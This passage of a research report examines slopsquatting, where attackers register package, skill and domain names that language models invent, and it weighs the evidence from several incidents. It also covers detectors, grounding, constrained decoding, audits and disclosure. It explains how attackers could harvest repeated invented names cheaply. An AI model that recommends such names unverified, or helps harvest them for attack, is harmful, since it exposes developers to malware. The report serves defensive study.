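Even a package recorded as malware may not have been uploaded by a criminal. Some bug bounty researchers, who earn rewards for finding security holes, upload test packages to demonstrate them. Bug bounty researchers accounted for between 25% and 41% of the malicious packages added to the public database OSV from October 2024 to January 2025, according to notes for a show by OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages.

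The 1% also doesn't show that the registrants got the names from a model. Models and developers both come up with plausible package names, so some will coincide. Churilov compared invented names only with one another. Estimating how many registrations are coincidences would require a control list of equally plausible names that no model had produced.

Few registrants seem to have chosen names by how often models repeat them. Names that all five models invented came up far more often than the rest, yet about 1% of each group was registered. An attacker who ranked names by frequency would have started with the common ones. This evidence is weak, because the registries block many of the common names.

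Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had already hosted malware, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. These are not among the 2,282 names in the experiment. npm has put its own placeholders on the 13 npm names, and nobody else can publish under them, so they don't fit Churilov's description of the 23 as natural targets for slopsquatting. It is unknown whether outsiders could take the 10 PyPI names.

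This overlap doesn't mean the malware authors consulted a model. Typosquatters choose names close to those of popular packages, and many of the names that models invent are also close to real ones. A model may also have learned some of these names from code that used the malicious packages or from reports about them.

### What download counts measure

In a placeholder test, a researcher registers an invented name with a harmless package and counts the downloads to estimate demand. Lanyado did this with huggingface-cli and reported more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months. He also uploaded a package with a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. This was a sensible control, but he didn't publish its download count or his method of correcting for scanners.

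Other accounts differ on the details. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, but says it isn't clear whether generated code caused them. The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) dates the upload to December, while Willison (2024) dates it to January. Different counting periods might explain some, but not necessarily all, of the gap between 15,000 and 30,000.

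Even an exact count would not show why people downloaded the package. Some developers may have guessed its name from that of the real command. According to The Register, the installation instructions for a project from the Chinese company Alibaba included the wrong command by February 2024. Anyone who followed those instructions added to the count without asking a model. If a model wrote that line, its invention caused those downloads, but they may all have come from a single answer.

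The market research firm IDC nevertheless called the test "proof positive" of developers' blind trust. A comparison with names found in documentation suggests more caution. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen (2026), who works for the security company Aikido, looked for missing packages in instructions that use npx, a tool that runs JavaScript commands and offers to install a package if it isn't already present. Eriksen had first encountered the problem in a project's documentation, which told users to run a package that nobody had published.

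Aikido claimed 128 such names, 14 of them in July 2025 and the rest by January 2026. Together they had 121,539 downloads in seven months. The most popular was openapi-generator-cli, with 48,356. The real package is @openapitools/openapi-generator-cli, so users apparently left out the first part. As with huggingface-cli, people knew the command and assumed that the package had the same name. A model may have written some of these instructions, but people could make the same mistake without one. Ordinary confusion can therefore produce tens of thousands of downloads for a missing name.

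Automated traffic also inflates download counts. Eriksen reports that every new version of a package gets 60 to 100 downloads from security scanners and from mirrors, which are copies of the registry. For 128 packages with one version each, that makes 7,680 to 12,800 downloads, or 6% to 11% of the total. This traffic barely changes the counts for the most popular names, but it can account for every download of a minor one. For example, git-scripts-pre-push had only 93 downloads even though Eriksen found 126 references to it in npm packages, so the number of references to a name is a poor guide to how many people use it.

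*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) describes the most widely reported recent case. On 14 January 2026, Eriksen claimed the npm name react-codeshift, which blends the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. By then, 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions to run it. 張 later reported that the 237 repositories had automatically downloaded the package, but Eriksen says only that they referred to it.

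Eriksen traced all 237 to one change in October 2025, which added 47 model-written skills to a single repository, so they are not separate inventions. About 100 were direct copies of that repository with the file in its original place. One user had copied the file into more than 30 repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese.

An invented name can spread even if models almost never repeat it. A model may have produced react-codeshift in only one session, but every agent that loaded the skill file then received the same command. Eriksen found the name by searching public files, and an auditor who only prompted models could miss it.

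Demand for react-codeshift was small. It had about 74 downloads on the day Eriksen published it, which is normal for scanners and mirrors, and then 12 over the next five days. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill, since an unused placeholder normally drops to zero. That is plausible, but they could also have come from people who copied the command or from late scans.

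A better test would compare pairs of equally plausible names, one that models invent and one that they don't. A researcher could check that neither name appears in public files, then publish one version of each on the same day. The difference in downloads would be a fair estimate of how many downloads models cause. Registries could make the same comparison without publishing anything, by counting requests for names that don't exist.

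### Phishing domains that models had already produced

Unit 42 makes the strongest claim that attackers are already using invented names. It watched new domain registrations for matches with the roughly 250,000 unregistered domains that its two models had produced. Its summary says that it predicted domains 18 to 51 days before attackers registered them, although the cases it describes start at 23 days:

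| Organisation the domain imitated | When somebody registered it | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Online marketplace of a postal service | 23 days after the models gave it | The attacker also used an AI coding assistant |
| European retail bank | 35 days after | The domain had been registered before |
| Sports betting company | 40 days after | Same registrant as the next one |
| Competing betting company | 45 days after | Registered within 18 minutes of the other |
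| Postal delivery service | 51 days after | None reported |
| Bank in the United Arab Emirates | 11 months before | The models gave it after the attack had begun |

These cases show that models can produce a domain before a phisher uses it, but not that the phisher got it from a model. Phishers want addresses that customers will believe, and several of these are a brand name plus an ordinary word such as "login" or "business". A person and a model could arrive at such a name independently. The bank in the Emirates is an example, since the attacker chose the domain 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it.

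In the marketplace case, Unit 42 concludes that its own system and the attacker reached the domain "via the same mechanism", a language model's prediction, because the attacker had used an AI coding assistant. But in the session logs, as Unit 42 describes them, the assistant copied the look of real shops, wrote the server software and built a control channel on Telegram. None of this involves choosing a domain. Many criminals who write software now use such assistants, so the attacker's use of one is weak evidence about where the name came from.

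Unit 42 also argues that its models invented these domains and didn't learn them in training, because both models came out before anybody registered the malicious ones. The dates are wrong for the bank in the Emirates, whose domain was registered on 1 April 2025, before one of the models came out that June. Training data usually end months before a release, so that model probably hadn't seen the phishing site. But the European bank's domain had been registered previously, and a model could have remembered an old address.

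Unit 42 gives no base rate for comparison. Suppose that one plausible domain in 50,000 attracts a phisher within two months, whether or not a model has ever produced it. A list of 250,000 would then contain about five such domains by chance, and Unit 42 describes five cases in which a model produced the domain before a phisher used it. It doesn't report how many domains on its list somebody registered in total, or how many of those turned out to be harmless.

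A control list would supply the base rate. For each brand, a researcher could combine the name with words that phishers commonly add, keep only the unregistered domains that no model had produced, and match them to the models' domains by length and ending. Both lists would need watching for the same period. If *a* of the *n* domains from models became malicious, and *b* of the *m* controls did, the number to report is the ratio of the two rates:

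$$R = \frac{a/n}{b/m}$$

A ratio near 1 would mean that the models' list was no better than simple guessing, while a ratio of 10 would make the list a valuable warning system. With only a handful of cases, the ratio would be very uncertain. If the lists were equally long, the difference between five malicious registrations on one and ten on the other could easily be due to chance.

A high ratio still wouldn't prove that phishers consult models, because models learn naming habits from the same web that phishers read. Better evidence would be a prompt for likely domains in an attacker's files, or a run of registered names so odd that people would be unlikely to choose them. A company that only wants to block phishing sites early, though, would care less about the cause than about the share of new phishing domains that the list catches. Unit 42 doesn't report that share either, and catching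 five domains could be impressive out of 20 or nearly useless out of 10,000.

None of the six cases includes a documented victim who reached the site through a model's answer. The attackers could have sent people there by text message, email or advertising, as phishers normally do. Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42, also sells products that detect and block such domains, and the post ends with a list of those products. This commercial interest is a reason to want the control list before accepting that "adversaries are actively weaponizing" invented domains, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

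Unit 42 also found that threat databases already listed 13,229 of the addresses its models produced, or 0.61%, as malicious. These addresses could harm a user who followed them, but the models may have learned them rather than invented them, so they aren't evidence that anyone registered an invented address.

### The August 2026 npm campaign

In early August 2026, somebody published hundreds of malicious packages on npm within about two days. The packages carried software that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows, Mac or Linux computer. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* announced the campaign and counted 788. Despite its title, the post says only that the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". It doesn't describe any test of whether a model produced the names.

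Reports applied the label with more certainty as it spread. The Hacker News (2026) repeated the cautious sentence, but Loupia's (2026) headline, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, stated as fact that the packages exploit AI hallucinations. Other reports described the same event differently. ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware* (2026) called it typosquatting. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) noted that many names combined terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" with other words, and didn't mention models.

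The security company CloudSEK (2026) later found a better explanation. It identified 993 packages and concluded that they copy the private package names of one Russian bank, T-Bank (formerly Tinkoff). This technique is called dependency confusion, and it targets companies that keep private packages on their own servers. If a company's build system also looks for those names on a public registry, an outsider who publishes a package under the same name may get it installed.

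CloudSEK has two main kinds of evidence. Of the 993 names, 850 begin with prefixes that belong to the bank's products and internal tools, and some contain detailed paths to internal services that an outsider could hardly guess. The malware also looks for the bank's internal package server before it contacts the attacker, and continues only if it gets an answer. OpenSourceMalware had found the same server address in the Mac version but thought it might be a connectivity check or a decoy. CloudSEK ran the malware three times, and each time its first network request was for that server.

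Other records fit this reading. OSV's entry for one of the packages, *MAL-2026-12847* (2026), gives a name that includes "tinkoff". OpenSourceMalware suspects that the campaign grew out of an earlier one called Moika, which OSV's *MAL-2026-5032* (2026) describes as dependency confusion. SafeDep (2026) reports that one package in that campaign impersonated a payment tool from Sberbank, another Russian bank.

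Neither OpenSourceMalware nor CloudSEK reports asking models for packages and comparing the answers with the published names. Such a test would be easy to run, and the models might produce a few of the more generic names. They seem unlikely to produce the internal service paths, though, unless the bank's own files had leaked into their training data, in which case they would be repeating real names.

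The label affects what a company should do. A list of names that models tend to invent would not have protected T-Bank, but a build system that never looks for private packages on a public registry would have. Counting the campaign as slopsquatting would also add almost 1,000 malicious packages to a record in which Churilov's experiment found one. CloudSEK found no evidence that any of the 993 packages had led to a successful compromise.

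### What would count as proof

Reports of other attacks tend to have the same gap. The notes for OpenSourceMalware's show give another npm package as an example of attackers exploiting an invented name, and say that it had 168,000 downloads and was still available after it was reported. A count that large deserves investigation, but like Lanyado's, it doesn't separate downloads by people who followed a model from those by scanners, automated builds and people who copied an instruction.

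Nobody has shown that whoever made the mass upload to PyPI in June 2025 chose the package names because models suggested them.

To prove the whole sequence, an investigator would need three records from one incident: the answer in which the model gave the name, a log showing that the user or agent installed the package as a result, and a registration date later than the model's first known use of the name. Chatbot users seldom keep the model's answer. Coding agents often save the answer and the install command in one transcript, so incidents involving agents should be easier to trace if somebody preserves the transcripts before cleaning the machine.

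## Using repetition to audit models and protect users

The simplest way to look for a fabrication without consulting an outside source is to ask the model the same question again and see whether its answer changes. This catches fabrications that vary but misses those that recur every time, which are the most useful to an attacker. Repetition also helps auditors, because the more often a model repeats an invented name, the fewer runs they need to find it.

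### Detectors that look for disagreement

The best-known detector of this kind is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed to catch arbitrary errors. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Another model compares pairs of answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, a test that *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) calls "bidirectional entailment".
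3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread.

In the simplest version, if a share $p_i$ of the answers falls into group *i*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

| Ten answers to one question | Entropy |
|---|---:|
| Ten different inventions | 2.30 |
| Two inventions, five times each | 0.69 |
| One invention eight times and two others once each | 0.64 |
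| The same invention ten times | 0 |
| The correct answer ten times | 0 |

The detector flags an answer if the entropy is above a chosen threshold. It would flag the ten different inventions, but it can't distinguish an invention repeated ten times from a correct answer repeated ten times.

Identifiers need to be grouped by exact spelling. If a model gives four differently spelled names for the same skill, an installer would treat them as four separate skills, but grouping by meaning could put them all together and give an entropy of 0. Grouping by exact spelling would give an entropy of 1.39 if each name appeared equally often.

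Generating ten answers per question also takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to estimate semantic entropy with 41% fewer answers on average. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a simple classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activity. Both methods need less computation but still measure semantic entropy, so they probably miss the same repeated errors.

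*Too Consistent to Detect* tested how well semantic entropy detects errors from four open-weight models on two sets of questions. It used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 for errors that the model repeated in every sample. The lower figures partly result from how the test chose the errors, because entropy is near zero when all the samples agree, while some correct answers vary and have higher entropy.

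Repeated errors may also make up a growing share of the total. Among nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. Those models date from 2024, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

Changing the format of a question can reveal some errors that repeated sampling misses. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions in several formats, for example with the options reordered. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, the models answered more than half of the questions differently depending on the format, though their accuracy hardly changed. The researchers conclude that existing detectors mostly measure consistency, not correctness, and that persistent errors require outside fact-checking or better training data.

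Telling a model to be more careful doesn't reliably help. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that asking models to reflect on their answers was ineffective, and that training them to reject wrong answers removed fewer of their confident errors than of their other errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) finds that models can be wrong with high certainty even on questions they can answer correctly.

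### Using a second model to find repeated errors

A second model can often help because it may not make the same mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a model's answers with each other and with other models' answers. If $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity between answers, from 0 to 1, the extra uncertainty that the other models reveal is

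$$\bar{s}(\text{own}, \text{own}) - \bar{s}(\text{own}, \text{others})$$

If a model invents the same answer ten times and the other models give completely different answers, the result is 1 − 0 = 1. If the others all invent that same answer too, the result is 1 − 1 = 0, and the measure misses the error. On the factual questions in SimpleQA, adding this measure to the usual one raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both improvements are useful, but Sonnet's score is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

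*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the words of one model's answer are under a second model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, this measure predicted correctness better than the first model's entropy in 12 of 15 pairings.

*Too Consistent to Detect* trained classifiers on a second model's internal activity as it read the first model's answer. Combining these with classifiers trained on the first model's own activity raised the AUROC for detecting repeated errors from 0.69–0.86 to 0.79–0.93. In one test, a classifier that used only a larger second model scored 0.87, compared with 0.83 for one that used only the first model. This suggests that outsiders could use the method on a closed model by having a second model read its answers, though they would need a set of answers already marked right or wrong to train the classifier.

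### Asking models to check names or vote on them

Asking a model whether a name exists takes less computation than repeating a prompt many times. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found that models judged whether package names they had generated were real with over 75% accuracy in three of four cases. Yuan and colleagues asked seven models the same kind of question about skill names and got a balanced accuracy of only 51%. This measure averages the success rates on real and invented names, so guessing gives 50%. The models rejected about 91% of the invented names but also 90% of the real ones.

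The results for packages and skills aren't directly comparable. Plain accuracy depends on the mix of real and invented names, so a model that rejected every name would score 75% if three-quarters of them were invented. The models tested on packages had also seen many real packages in training, while most of the models in the skills study were trained before the skills standard existed.

A "yes" from the models gave users very little evidence that a name was real. The published figures imply that about 27% of the names in the test were invented. Among the names that got a "yes", 22.7% were invented.

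Models checked names they had generated about as accurately as names from other models, with balanced accuracy of 51% and 53%. Yuan and colleagues argue that models are worse at checking their own output, because the same tendencies that produced a name also affect the check. Overall accuracy was lower for names a model had generated itself, at 32.2% compared with 46.6%, but most of that gap probably arose because the test on other models' names contained more invented ones and the models rejected nearly everything.

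A model can also check its answer and then rewrite it. In the skills study, this lowered the fabrication rate from 40.8% to 33.2%, but the share of prompts with no recommendation rose from 73.9% to 87.4%. Li and Gao (2025) had better results with packages in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*. They told models to confirm that each package existed and then regenerate the code, which halved the fabrication rate while the number of packages stayed similar.

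Requiring two models to agree on a name removed 92.8% of the invented skill names in Yuan and colleagues' data and kept 44.8% of the real ones. Requiring three removed over 98% of the invented names but kept only 21.9% of the real ones. The 92.8% comes from the study's doubtful totals for shared names, and it counts each distinct name once, however often models recommend it. Three of the study's 12 configurations ran GPT-5.4-mini, so two configurations that agreed on a name could have been running the same model.

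The test also seems to accept a name if two configurations gave it anywhere in the 15,000 prompts. In practice, two models would have to give the same name in answer to one user's question. This stricter vote would remove more invented names, but also more real ones.

Voting across models can fail to catch the invented package names most useful to attackers. All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 names, so even a unanimous vote could let those names through.

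Voting has similar problems with factual questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

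Models are less likely to agree on a wrong answer when they write their own answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* looked at questions on which one Qwen model repeated the same error every time, and found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of them.

Choosing more diverse models helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, but the largest reduction was only 4.3 per 100 questions. On that benchmark, they also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers and left 5.5 more questions unanswered per 100.

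### Looking up the name

Looking up a package name in the registry takes little effort and doesn't depend on any model's judgement. It stops a user from trying to install a package under a name that nobody has published, but that attempt would usually just produce an error. The danger is that an attacker has already registered the name, in which case it passes the check because the lookup finds a package.

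A package's age can help identify invented names. If a model without web search recommends a package that first appeared after its training data ended, it can't have learned about the package, so it probably invented the name and somebody has since registered it. An installer could hold such packages until a person reviews them. This wouldn't work for models that search the web, because they can find new packages legitimately, and it would miss packages that attackers registered before the training data ended.

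Filters that look for misspellings of popular names catch few invented skills. Yuan and colleagues found that only 9.3% of invented names were close enough to a real skill's name to look like a misspelling, and half were at least six single-character edits away. Such filters should work better for packages, since just over half of Churilov's 104 shared names are one character away from a registered package's name.

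Li and Gao propose a program that would check generated code before it reaches the developer. It would look for invented packages, domains and GitHub accounts, and for real components that are outdated or vulnerable. A developer could use it with any model, but it would need evidence such as the package's age to recognise an invented name that an attacker had already registered.

### Giving the model real names

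Grounding means giving the model real entries before it answers. Yuan and colleagues built a searchable index of real skills, found the ten closest to each prompt, and told the model to recommend only from those. In tests of four open-weight models on 2,000 prompts, this lowered the average fabrication rate from 40.8% to 3.2%.

The effect on usefulness was mixed. The table shows how often each model named the correct skill when one existed.

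| Model | Without grounding, % | With grounding, % |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ministral-3 8B | 1.7 | 12.9 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 2.2 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 16.5 | 10.0 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B | 20.7 | 16.0 |

The two weaker models improved a lot and the two stronger ones got worse. With grounding, all four models recommended a skill more often, and the average share of correct recommendations rose from 10.3% to 13.6%. These figures don't support Yuan and colleagues' claim that grounding makes agents safer mainly because they answer less. The main problem is that even the best grounded model was right only 16% of the time. A grounded model can still recommend a real skill that does the wrong job, and if an attacker has published a skill under an invented name, the index may include it.

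Grounding has been less reliable for packages. Djire and colleagues tested seven defences on eight small open-weight models. The table shows the average fabrication rate for three of the defences, weighting each model equally.

| Language | No defence, % | Grounding, % | Greedy decoding, % | Self-check and rewrite, % |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Python | 22.2 | 11.5 | 19.4 | 19.0 |
| JavaScript | 23.4 | 36.1 | 18.2 | 18.1 |
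| Ruby | 35.1 | 11.7 | 30.3 | 31.9 |
| Rust | 38.2 | 13.3 | 34.7 | 33.4 |
| All four | 29.7 | 18.1 | 25.6 | 25.6 |

Grounding helped most in three languages, but it made seven of the eight models worse in JavaScript. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with their npm index or the way they searched it. The index is therefore part of the configuration and needs its own tests. Ganesh and colleagues found that retrieval can also add inconsistency, because a reworded question may bring up different documents.

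Among the methods Djire and colleagues compared, greedy decoding scored best on both fabrication and usefulness. It may still help attackers, because the remaining fabrications recur almost every time a prompt is repeated. None of these comparisons of defences measured how often fabrications repeat, so they don't show how much each defence reduces an attacker's yield.

When the user's prompt contained an invented package name, either grounding or self-checking had the lowest fabrication rate in 29 of 32 combinations of model and language. Methods that only changed how the model picked tokens gave inconsistent protection. Those methods don't check whether a package exists, so they can't correct a false name that is already in the prompt.

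### Restricting the model to registry entries

Software can also prevent a model from writing an unregistered name. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a list of 706,618 names from PyPI. When the model's output reaches a package name after "pip install", the program sets the probability of any continuation that can't lead to a listed name to zero at each token. The model can end the name only when the text so far is a complete entry on the list.

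The fabrication rate fell to zero for all five models in the test, each with about seven or eight billion parameters. Generation took between 7% and 28% longer, and the models' scores on the programming test HumanEval didn't change. Retraining one DeepSeek model on examples without invented packages lowered its fabrication rate from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its HumanEval score dropped from 72.6% to 45.7%.

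The zero follows from the design, since a model restricted to names on the list can't invent one, but it doesn't show that the packages were suitable. Liu and colleagues give the example of Google's Protocol Buffers, whose Python package is called protobuf. If the model starts the name with "google-", it can't go back and has to complete the name of some other real package. The user then gets an unrelated package instead of an error message.

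The current version also covers only "pip install" commands in chat answers. Liu and colleagues haven't tested configuration files, which developers and agents can also use to add packages. The method requires control over how the model picks tokens, so a developer who uses a closed model usually can't add it.

If an attacker registers an invented name, the next update to the package list will add it, and the model can recommend it again. Waiting several weeks before adding new packages would give security scanners more time to check them, but it would also keep the model from recommending genuine new packages during that time.

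### How to audit a model

An audit runs the same prompts repeatedly and lists the inventions that return. The weaknesses of existing studies suggest the following procedure:

1. Fix the configuration. Record the model version, settings, system prompt, tools, application version and date. If the service accepts only a general label such as "deepseek-chat", save the version identifier that comes back with each answer.
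2. Collect realistic prompts that the developer hasn't seen. Include recent projects, and group prompts that ask for nearly the same thing. Keep half of the groups aside to test coverage.
3. Choose the number of runs. Run every prompt three times to find inventions, then run the prompts that produced one another 30 times. Calculate repeat rates only from the new runs.
4. Validate each name against the live registry on the same day. Allow for standard modules and import names, and record when any matching package first appeared.
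5. Report the fabrication rate, repeat rates, overlap between models and coverage on the held-out prompts, all with intervals. Also report refusals and how many names outsiders could register.
6. Keep the full answers and the results of each lookup, so that others can correct mistakes.
7. Repeat the audit at each release, using the old prompts and some new ones.

Running a prompt three times gives an 87.5% chance of finding a name that appears in half the answers, and a 27% chance of finding one that appears in 10% of them. If the first three runs find the rarer name, thirty more have a 96% chance of showing it again. An audit that ran 5,000 prompts three times each, then 300 of them thirty more times, would need 24,000 answers. At Churilov's prices, this would cost about $140. Auditing agents that search and run code for several minutes would cost far more.

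The intervals should reflect the number of prompts, not the number of answers. Thirty answers to one prompt are often nearly identical, so treating all 9,000 answers as independent would make the results look much more precise than they are. One solution is a bootstrap, which draws 300 prompts at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

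If a model invents nothing in one run of each of *n* prompts, the upper limit on its true rate of invention is about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. An audit of 3,000 prompts that finds no inventions is therefore compatible with a rate of one per 1,000 prompts. If the prompts aren't typical of what users ask, the rate users encounter could be even higher.

Comparisons between releases should track individual names. Suppose 40 invented names had repeat rates above 50% in the old version and 25 do in the new one. The model has improved, but if 20 of those 25 are new, the old list would protect users against only the other five.

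An audit can't find fabrications on subjects that its prompts don't cover. This favors the attacker, who may need only one neglected subject, while the auditor has to cover as many as possible. An audit can also miss names that appear rarely in answers to very popular questions, or that appear only when an application adds a user's memory or files to the prompt. It won't find a name like react-codeshift, which spread through copied skill files, unless someone also searches public files. And it can't show how many users install what the model recommends.

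False facts are harder to audit because there is often no list to check them against. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether one number is larger or smaller than another. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so an auditor can prove the error without knowing the answer. The test misses a model that accepts only the false claim, as a consistently wrong model probably would.

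### Watchlists, blocks and reserved names

Once an audit finds repeated names, defenders can monitor or block them. There is little published evidence on how well this works, but the main options have different drawbacks.

| Measure | Who can do it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send an alert when somebody registers a listed name | Registries and security companies | Staff have to inspect each new package |
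| Refuse to install listed names | Companies and developers of agents | The list needs updating and may block a genuine new package |
| Block the name for everyone | Registries | Honest publishers can't use it |
| Publish a harmless placeholder | Project owners and researchers | It needs upkeep and may break rules against squatting |

Churilov's data allow a rough comparison between alerts and blocks. By November 2026, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that models invented in April. With alerts for every name, the registries would have had 25 packages to inspect in about seven months. Blocking every name would have stopped one package known to contain malware, but also 24 others, most of which may be genuine projects.

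Alerts therefore seem better for most names, because they require few resources and leave the names available to honest publishers. Blocking makes more sense for the few names that several models repeat often. Blocking the 53 names on Churilov's earlier list that outsiders could register would have been a small loss, since PyPI and npm already hold about five million names. npm has similarly put its own placeholders on names that once hosted malware.

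Yuan and colleagues support reserving the skill names that models often invent, but warn that this can't replace an exact lookup because too many of the invented names come from only one model. They recommend that agents choose skills from an authenticated index and refuse any name they can't match to a specific skill file. Somebody would have to decide which publishers belong in the index, which open registries mostly avoid doing.

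A project's owner is often the best person to register an invented name, since the owner can publish a package that directs users to the real one. Such a package has a function, so it is less likely than an empty placeholder to break npm's rule against squatting. This works only when the invented name clearly refers to one project. A name like classification-model-builder describes a task, so no project has a better claim to it than any other.

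### Whether to publish the names

Spracklen and colleagues share their list only with verified researchers, while Yuan and colleagues released all of their prompts and the models' responses.

The main reason to withhold a list is that publishing it saves attackers work, but it may not save them much. An attacker could run the audit above for about $140, and the names that repeat most are the easiest to rediscover. Publishing the prompts also gives away much of the list, because anyone can run them on the same model. Withholding the names is therefore most likely to deter people who would copy a list but wouldn't bother to make one. Churilov's accidental publication had no visible effect on registrations, although the test was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

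Publication lets others find mistakes. For example, anyone can recount the shared names in Yuan and colleagues' data. A public list would also help companies that run their own package servers block names without waiting for a registry. Not all of these benefits require immediate publication, since a researcher can give the full data to reviewers and registries first.

A reasonable compromise is for the researcher to publish the method and overall results immediately and send the names privately to the registries with a deadline. After the deadline, the researcher could publish the names that outsiders can no longer register. The strongest reason for continued secrecy applies to names that repeat often and that outsiders can still register. The held-out prompts should also stay private, to keep those names secret and to prevent developers from training on the next audit's questions.

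Another option is to publish a cryptographic hash of each name, a fixed code calculated from its text. A company could hash a package's name before installing it and check whether the hash was on the list, without being able to read the other names. But an attacker who had collected names from a model could run the same check and learn which ones researchers had also found.

False statements about people need stricter handling. Publishing a list of crimes that a model falsely attributes to someone would repeat the accusations to new readers, and no registry could block them. An auditor who finds a false statement of this kind can send the prompt and the repeat rate to the model's developer and the person concerned, and publish only the total number of such statements.
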